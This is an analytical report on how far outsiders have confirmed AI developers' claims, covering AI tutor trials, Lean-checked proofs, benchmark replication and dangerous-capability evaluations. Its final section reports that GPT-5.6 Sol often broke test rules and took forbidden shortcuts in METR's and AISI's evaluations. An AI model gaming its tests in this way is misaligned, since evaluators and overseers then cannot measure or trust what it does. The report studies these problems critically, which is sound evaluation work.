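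The trial also can't show how LearnLM would do without supervision. The tutors approved 76.4% of its messages with at most a tiny change, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. When they stepped in, they most often did so to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. Without a human checking, students would probably be more bored and frustrated.

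In the Eedi trial, the chat opened automatically when students made a mistake, and Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the tutor as human. Khanmigo's users had to start most conversations themselves and knew they were talking to software. The Eedi trial therefore avoided the difficulty that seems to have limited Khanmigo.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google has stronger evidence for Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini app that helps students work through a problem step by step. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons.

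The effect size was 0.258, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. That is large for a short programme, but the interval is wide enough that the true effect could be very small.

Google took several precautions against the bias that Wolf and colleagues found. It registered its analysis plan in advance and paid an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Oxford MeasurEd calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. Google's main result covers every student in the Gemini classes, and Google separately reports the higher figure of 0.380 for students who completed the requested 12 hours. Khan's preferred figure for Khanmigo involves a similar adjustment.

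The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students in the final balanced sample, about a fifth fewer than enrolled, though it records that dropping out was unrelated to whether a class had Gemini. The data are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Gemini was also only one of the changes in the Gemini classes. Teachers in those classes set objectives and wrote starter questions, then students worked in pairs on a tablet or computer, and the class discussed the results. Teachers in the other classes had the same training, a strength of the design, but kept teaching ordinary lessons. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the pair work or the discussions. Google's report says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

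Google's comparison with normal schooling makes the result sound more certain than it is. The report equates a gain of 0.258 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure in years is so large because students in poorer countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Under the same conversion, the interval around the estimate runs from about two months to more than three years.

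Stronger students gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a student's first score. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. The lower figure is close to the Khanmigo result for American students who were behind in maths, but the settings differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

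### What the wider research supports

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker and colleagues, November 2026) reviews a database of research on AI in schools. The database held 1,686 papers by the end of June, and the review counts 52 of them, about 3%, as studies that can test cause and effect. The team may have missed some good studies, because a language model screened the most recent papers before researchers read the remaining ones, and most papers in the database are preprints.

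The review found that AI is more promising when students use it to understand something than when it does the work for them, but neither use improves learning consistently. It found no evidence on whether any gains last over the long term. Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and only five of the 28 that tested tools for students were in American schools.

Results are also mixed for tutors that withhold answers, as Khanmigo does, so a company can't assume that a chatbot teaches well just because it withholds them. In the Turkish trial, such a tutor was safer than an ordinary chatbot. But in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on the final test than those who first had to work through hints.

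Two studies covering 25 schools looked at Coursemojo, a product for English lessons in American schools. The 11- and 12-year-olds who used it scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state test and 10.5 points higher on the Texas one. In the second study, scores on the MAP reading test did not differ significantly. Neither study assigned students at random, so the schools or teachers that used Coursemojo may have been different to begin with. The review also gives no standard deviations for these tests, so the gains can't be compared with the other effect sizes here.

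AI may be more useful as an assistant to a human tutor. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a tutor could say next during an online maths session. In a two-month trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 students from American schools in poorer areas, students whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The gain was largest for students of the least experienced tutors. As in the Eedi trial, the students were already talking to a tutor.

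Small trials with a fixed timetable have reported larger gains. Oreopoulos and Low cite a WhatsApp maths tutor called Rori, which had an effect of about 0.36 in Ghanaian schools with two sessions a week. They also cite a Harvard physics experiment in which students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test given immediately afterwards. Google's report cites only two studies as signs that AI can support students well, a World Bank trial in Nigeria and Google's own trial with Eedi.

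Other recent results are less encouraging. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies. In one, a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle school students. In the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports on a British study of an AI tool that had trouble giving students good feedback. The British government plans to provide AI tutors to disadvantaged students.

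Vendors can also point to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. These are a poor substitute for good individual trials here, because combining weak or selectively published studies makes an estimate more precise without making it more accurate. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026), Barshay reports that a recent audit examined 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All of them had found a benefit, but the audit uncovered serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed.

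### Claims that no outsider has tested

Several of the claims above have no results from an independent trial yet:

- LearnLM on Eedi. Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial of their own in 2026, with 1,525 students and a standardised test, according to Eedi's *Launched*. An outside trial is due to run in the 2026–27 school year with around 5,900 students (J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*).
- Guided Learning in Gemini. The research organisation Verian will test it as a homework aid for English students aged 13 and 14 in 2027. The trial is one of three in Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*.
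- The new version of Khanmigo, which Khan Academy released to its partner districts after the Tennessee trial had ended.

The outside trials of LearnLM and Gemini will be especially useful because their results can be compared with those the makers have already published. The comparison will show whether the developer effect that Wolf and colleagues found in older programmes also applies to AI tutors. There are too few pairs of maker and outside trials to tell yet.

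### Do products change too fast for trials?

Makers often reply that a trial tests an old product. Khan, for example, says his organisation has rebuilt Khanmigo as part of the practice itself, so students no longer have to open it. The objection is reasonable in general because trials can take years. RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor began before the iPhone existed and reported its results in 2013. But there is already some evidence on whether the changes to AI tutors are likely to matter.

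Khan Academy made one such change during the Tennessee trial. From 29 January 2026, Khanmigo opened by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, even after mistakes. The Stanford review includes a similar result from a trial with 90 university students learning to program. An AI tutor that offered help unprompted did not produce significantly larger gains than the same tutor when students had to ask. Neither result comes from the full redesign of Khanmigo, which goes further, but both are reasons to doubt that making a tutor more visible is enough.

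A better language model would not necessarily help either, because the students in Tennessee rarely asked Khanmigo anything. Oreopoulos and Low leave open the possibility that newer models might make a difference if features such as voice, or a memory of the student's earlier work, lead more students to talk to them.

Makers also don't apply this objection to results they like. Carnegie Learning's *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) cites the RAND trial, which had started 17 years earlier, to promote the company's current "artificial intelligence-powered software". Khan writes that "decades of independent data" prove that Khan Academy works, although the platform has surely changed since then. By the time Google and Eedi published their trial, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini and was advising anyone who wanted to repeat the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. If favourable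 trials of old versions count as evidence about a new one, so should unfavourable trials.

A trial can also take much less than seven years. Google published the report on its Sierra Leone trial about seven months after the first lessons. It released a new version of Gemini during the trial, and the classes switched to it. The result therefore applies to Guided Learning as schools would use it, with updates, rather than to one model.

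But an eight-week trial can't show whether the gains last, and some of them may come from novelty. Teachers in Sierra Leone said students rushed to class for their sessions with Gemini. In Tennessee, students still in the remedial sessions increased their practice from 42 minutes a week in autumn 2025 to 48 in spring 2026, but still started only about 2.6 chats a week with Khanmigo. They therefore used the tutor about an eighth less often per minute of practice.

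## Which kinds of claim have proved reliable?

In the known cases, claims have tended to be more reliable when outsiders could easily check the AI's output. Checking can take anywhere from an afternoon on an ordinary computer to the months or years needed for a school trial of an AI tutor. Claims have mostly held up where the developer published something that others could check without its help, such as a mathematical proof. Claims that call for a new experiment, a search of old literature or a look at private records have held up less often, or have hardly been tested. There are exceptions in both directions.

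### Proofs that a computer can check

Many of the proofs that AI developers published in 2026 came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An outsider who wants to check one has to:

1. Run the file through their own copy of Lean, whose core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones.
2. Have Lean list everything the proof assumes. A file can contain an unfinished step that Lean has been told to accept, or an extra assumption that makes the theorem trivial.
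3. Read the theorem and its definitions, and make sure they match the announcement.

A computer does nearly all the work in the first two steps, but the third takes an expert.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced on 26 October 2026, is a good example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as

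2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The algorithm therefore eventually beats 2^(cn) for any c, and the hypothesis is false.

Other people soon reached the same conclusion with different proofs. Anthropic released a separate proof, and within two days of OpenAI's announcement Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a version meant to be simple. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These proofs confirm the result better than rerunning OpenAI's Lean file would, because they wouldn't share any mistake in how the file states the theorem.

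Szeider carried out the third step in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that attains OpenAI's best bound does better than trying every choice only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. There is a hint of this in the formula above, where the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million variables even without the hidden constant.

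So the theorem is true and overturns a central assumption of its field, but it won't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster. The Lean files don't support the conclusion that AI has made hard computing problems easy.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean version.

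The three withdrawals are weak evidence for Lean because they all come from a single mistake. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts had a formalised main result, so a mistake in a manuscript picked at random would have had a 58% chance of being in one without a formalised main result. The better reason to trust the Lean papers is that Lean rejects any proof that depends on a wrong sign.

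Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says that AI-generated Lean code still needs certain tests before anyone relies on it. In many cases, including OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet done these tests systematically. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that could make it accept a false theorem.

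The lack of a Lean version is not much reason to doubt a proof, because some results are awkward to formalise. Fortnow's post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example in which the difficult part of a proof goes into Lean fairly easily. It is harder to formalise the claim that a program made of a few simple operations runs in a reasonable time, which was so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it on paper. He had started the post to explain why OpenAI's result on randomised computation with little memory had no Lean proof, but OpenAI released one before he published the post.

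### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Some answers are even easier to check than a Lean proof. Elliptic curves underlie much of modern cryptography, and the US standard curves come from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied in the late 1990s without explaining them. Some people suspected the agency had picked seeds that gave it a secret way in. In 2023, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 to anyone who could explain five of them. According to rumour, each seed was a hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint, of an English sentence.

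Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) announced that an internal Claude model had taken under half an hour to work out how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

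An outsider can check such an answer by starting the same generator from the same clock setting and comparing the output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even a search through a billion billion wrong settings would have less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of matching a given seed by luck. The check requires no trust in Anthropic, and because the seeds had been public for decades, nobody could adjust them to fit the answer.

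It does not completely rule out a backdoor, because an official could have tried many clock settings and kept a seed that suited the agency. But if the clock counted in seconds, a year offers only about 32 million settings to try, far fewer than a free choice of seeds would allow.

### Truth, novelty and credit

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or that the developer has credited the people whose work the proof uses.

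OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions raised questions about the theorem's meaning and the credit for it. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had long used it without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

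The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so a Lean file could have been valid without proving what OpenAI had announced. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In early November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the file's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, so the part that needed people took over a week. The committee accepted the result but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

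Credit was also disputed after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. The proof establishes that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents working on the problem, and that a Lean check gave other mathematicians confidence in the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American.

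OpenAI first announced its Navier-Stokes proof on a press call, before anyone outside the company had seen it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published version narrowed the claim to a fluid that starts at rest. An outside force presumably acts on the fluid, because it would otherwise stay at rest. Readers could see this limit only after OpenAI had published the paper and the Lean file.

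A month earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had included a Lean certificate for every result. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reported the objections that followed. The certificates could not resolve them, because a correct proof can still draw too heavily on other people's work without acknowledging it.

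The clearest false claim in this field was about novelty. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions already in the literature, as tokenfeed's *an ai disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years* reports. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the site marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

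Finding forgotten solutions is useful work, and the mathematics was presumably right, so the ten solutions would have passed if someone had written them in Lean. Bloom spotted the mistake easily because he knew the list and its limits, but a reader without that knowledge had no simple way to check.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its models disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős in combinatorial geometry. This time outside mathematicians reviewed the proof and published reflections in which they vouched for the result but described it modestly. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the proof would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned it up. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought belief in the conjecture had probably held human researchers back.

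### One success or a success rate

OpenAI can show that a conjecture is false with one correct proof, no matter how many attempts failed. But those failures matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model can do.

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model solved 372 of them, or about 9%. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) made the same point the day after the release, while calling it a day the field would never forget. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result used as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

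OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the number of attempts, which it had not done for the ten results in August (Willison, 2026). But outsiders can check only the successes. The 9% also depends on which problems OpenAI chose to try, so it is not a success rate on open problems in general. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the released GPT-6 Astra, a different model on a limited budget, settled about 3% of the unsolved Erdős problems.

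A problem's fame is also weak evidence of its difficulty. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts may spend less time on it. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If he is right, each result would still be true, but a list of famous results would be a poor guide to how a model handles a new problem.

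### Proofs that people have to read

Most mathematical arguments are still written in prose, and someone has to read them. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how Fortnow once spent many hours on a single early manuscript, and how he gave up on fully understanding some of the best-known theorems in his own field. At that rate, reading the October manuscripts without Lean versions would occupy many specialists. More than a dozen of the manuscripts had needed revisions by 8 October.

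The reliability of expert-graded claims depends a lot on who appoints the experts. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that its AI system had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both systems solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

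OpenAI's and Google's scores have both stood. OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone who doubted its marks could read the proofs themselves. But its claim to a gold medal was less secure than Google's. The threshold for gold was 35 points, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind pointed out that the official marking guidelines were not public and that losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold.

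Neither company had released the system it announced. MathArena ran publicly available models on the same six problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31%. A customer who tried to confirm the gold medals that month with a product on sale would have been disappointed, as people were when they tried the released o3.

A developer's own markers can be much too generous, as Nvidia's AI markers were at the 2026 Olympiad. If they approved all six solutions, and approval meant full marks, they would have given a perfect 42 instead of 30. The medallists who marked OpenAI's proofs in 2025 evidently marked more accurately, but an outsider could know this only by reading the proofs.

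OpenAI also had to correct itself after the first round of First Proof, in February 2026. The organisers posted ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI published its model's attempts and said that six had a high chance of being correct. After the organisers released their commentary and other mathematicians had checked the attempts, OpenAI accepted that one of the six was wrong.

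This was a much better kind of claim than Weil's post about the Erdős problems, because OpenAI had put a number on its confidence, published the attempts, and was nearly right. But OpenAI, which employs strong mathematicians, still could not reliably tell which of its model's proofs were sound. By the October 2026 round, the organisers had taken over the grading.

### Models that anyone can download

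When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't change that copy between tests, and outsiders can expose a false score within days.

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as the world's top open-source model. He said it had learned to correct its own mistakes. Artificial Analysis tested the published weights and found that they scored lower on MMLU than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. That version did better, but outsiders could not tell which model was running on the server. Some users suspected that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

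Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this in a post-mortem a month later. He said a bug in his testing code had inflated some of the scores. After he fixed it, the model's score fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on the mathematics test MATH, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on the school arithmetic test GSM8K. The 99.2% should have aroused suspicion anyway, because more than 1% of GSM8K's official answers are probably wrong, and a model that did all the arithmetic correctly would therefore score below 99%.

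Reflection 70B was unusual. Outsiders have reproduced the scores of many open-weight models to within a point or so, such as MiMo-V2-Flash's on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a more instructive case because outsiders ran it through so many different hosting companies. OpenAI had reported 92.5% on the 2025 AIME at high reasoning effort, without tools. Artificial Analysis got these scores:

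| Where the model ran | Score on the 2025 AIME |
|---|---|
| Several of the best hosts | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% |
| The worst host | 36.7% |

Tests on the best hosts confirmed OpenAI's figure. Microsoft's service scored lower because it was ignoring the effort setting and running the model at medium. Its score therefore confirmed the 80.0% that OpenAI had reported for medium effort. An outsider who had tested only the worst host would have accused OpenAI of inflating its score by 56 points.

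Outside testers who download a model's weights know which model they are testing, but they still have to run it properly. Having the weights also helps only if the developer's claim is about the model that people can download. Llama 4 Maverick's Arena rating was for a different version.

### The exceptions

Developers sometimes make false claims even when outsiders can easily check them. Reflection 70B's reported scores were wrong, as were the speed-ups claimed for Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, and both were easy to check. Ease of checking mostly affects how long an error lasts. It probably also encourages some developers to check their own work first, but a small company in a hurry to launch may not.

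Some claims have also held up under extensive checks. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated a speed-up close to the company's private figure. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements, because both estimates relied on the company's data.

Some easy checks confirm a misleading score, such as re-running Baidu's ERNIE on a public benchmark or Sakana AI's kernels in the company's own checking code. These cases fit poorly in a ranking of claims by how easy they are to check.

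Lean checks the proof itself, so it makes no difference how the model arrived at it or how many attempts it took. Re-running a benchmark instead repeats the developer's procedure, including any faults in the questions or the marking.

The good record in mathematics applies only partly to other work, because few jobs have an equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs. A program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, and inspecting a chatbot's hints won't show whether a student remembers the lesson a month later.

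### Claim types and the cost of checking them

The cases below are not a random sample, since each is on record only because someone chose to check it. Suppose developers make 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. If outsiders check 40 of the false claims, because they look suspicious, and 40 of the true ones, half of the checked claims will be false, compared with 5% of all claims. Developers can distort the record in the other direction by publishing mainly the outputs they expect to pass outside checks. The table is therefore better evidence of how each kind of claim goes wrong than of how often it does.

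| Type of claim | What a check requires | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof | Computer time, and an expert to read the statement | Exponential Time Hypothesis, Yang–Mills, Navier–Stokes | True; disputes over credit for the last two |
| An answer that reproduces known data | A short calculation | Elliptic-curve seeds | Confirmed |
| A proof in prose | Hours to months of experts' time | 2025 Olympiad, First Proof in February 2026, OpenAI's October manuscripts | Olympiad scores stood; one of six favoured First Proof answers was wrong; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts |
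| A claim to be first | Knowledge of the literature | GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | False |
| A score for a downloadable model | Suitable hardware or a reliable host | gpt-oss-120b, MiMo-V2-Flash, Reflection 70B | The first two held; Reflection 70B failed within days |
| A score for a closed model | Fees, and the same version and settings | GPQA Diamond, o3 on FrontierMath | Small gaps on GPQA Diamond; 15 points for o3 |
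| Published software | Building, running and reading the code | AI CUDA Engineer, Cursor's browser, Bun | Largest speed-ups were false; the browser worked after a few days; the main claims about Bun held |
| A benefit to users | A trial lasting weeks to years | GitHub Copilot, Khanmigo | Large or negative for programmers, depending on the work; small for students |
| A figure from private records | The developer's permission | Claude's 26% share of research work at Anthropic | No outsider has reproduced it |

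## Have outsiders confirmed what developers say about dangerous capabilities?

A developer wants its model to score well at launch, but it often needs low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as running a serious cyberattack on its own, to argue that the model is safe to release. Outsiders who have checked claims about these capabilities have mostly agreed with developers' conclusions but often found the evidence weak. Some important ratings have had no real outside test.

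### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means doing the research that produces better AI. Each area has two danger levels, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High in the first two areas and below High in self-improvement.

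The two High ratings are fairly easy to believe, because they commit OpenAI to safeguards that hinder some legitimate customers. The low self-improvement rating needs an outside check more. OpenAI bases it on five of its own tests. One uses 41 real bugs that came up in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult bugs.

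Outsiders can't repeat this test without OpenAI's private code. OpenAI explains how it set the danger threshold for each of its biology tests but not for its self-improvement tests, so readers can't tell how close Sol came to High.

### METR's three estimates

METR tested Sol and published its findings on 26 June 2026, before the model's general release. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model itself works for ten hours. METR calculates it in three steps:

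1. The model attempts over 100 software tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day.
2. METR records which attempts succeed.
3. It fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With Sol, the second step went wrong. The model broke the rules of the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard harness, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

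| Attempts that broke the rules | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model might succeed honestly in 40% of its attempts at a group of long tasks, break the rules in 30% and fail in 30%. If the tester counts rule-breaking as failure, the success rate is 40% and the tasks are longer than the model's horizon. The rate rises to 70% if the tester counts rule-breaking as success, or to 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester leaves those attempts out, and in both cases the tasks are shorter than the horizon.

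Few of METR's tasks take a person more than a day, so once a model passes most of the long ones, METR has little data to estimate where the curve ends. Excluding attempts made this worse, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's usual method, which counts forbidden shortcuts as failures, puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This may underrate Sol, because it could perhaps have done those tasks properly. Counting the shortcuts as successes almost certainly overrates it. METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

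METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model breaks the rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a different pattern in its cybersecurity tests, where Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. OpenAI suggests that Sol's behaviour may come from training meant to make it more persistent.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach the Critical level in self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The trend is weak evidence here, because a safety evaluation is partly meant to find out whether a new model has departed from it.

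The verdict also doesn't confirm OpenAI's rating, because OpenAI claimed that Sol was below High, while METR ruled out only Critical. In its system card, OpenAI summarises METR's work and reports that METR didn't trust the time-horizon result, but it leaves out the three figures, the highest of which was at least 24 times the lowest.

### What evaluators agree to in return for access

OpenAI gave METR more access and information than a customer gets. METR could use a version of Sol with fewer restrictions, read the model's full private reasoning, and follow a setup guide for OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI also answered questions about risk inside the company and described incidents that outsiders could not have seen.

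In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review was only for protecting secrets. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone because of the review.

However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That right may have covered METR's verdict on Sol, because the verdict relied partly on scores and incident reports from OpenAI. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it also calls the arrangement an excellent step forward.

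Anthropic had even more power over METR's review of its February 2026 risk report, because it could veto publication. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR published some sharp criticism. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact secrets but not block a whole review.

Neither case shows a developer misusing its power, though readers see only the evaluations that developers have allowed METR to publish.

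### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In the February report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the employees thought it could.

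METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with this evidence:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can push the result in one direction.
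- One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted this as a no. The accurate result was 15 out of 16.
- The survey opened by explaining that it was a main input for ruling a danger level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. AI could run all the experiments and speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction. The same objection applies to the part of METR's later verdict on Sol that concerns full automation.

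METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use with no credible sign that the model was automating a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the original report.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its users' or developer's work. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and was more confident because the model had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides useful evidence, but only after the decision to release a model, and it provides none for models that a company uses only internally.

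### Biology and cyberattacks

Outsiders have tested Sol's abilities in biology and cybersecurity more directly. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 55.5% on 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, from the non-profit research organisation SecureBio. SecureBio reported that Sol's best configuration scored 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test, apparently the same test or a close version of it. Each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 2-point gap means little. Human virologists averaged 22.1%.

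SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it had important weaknesses in judgement. That fits OpenAI's High rating.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI claimed that Sol was a "meaningful step up" but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Two outside groups found broadly the same level of ability. AISI found that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had access. In tests by Irregular, an AI security company, Sol solved 19 of 197 tasks involving unknown flaws in real products, and none of the nine hardest.

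The outside testers agree less about how much Sol improved on GPT-5.5. AISI gave Sol and GPT-5.5 ten attempts each at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Sol finished it seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Irregular rated Sol as equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. OpenAI describes the results of all these tests, including its partners', as a lower bound on what Sol can do.

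### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release, according to Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* Such a warning can be sincere and still help sell the company's work, because a model dangerous in this way is also impressive.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

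These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but not the stronger reading that it could break into almost anything. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it could attack a well-defended system. However, its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computation, so an attacker with more money might have got further.

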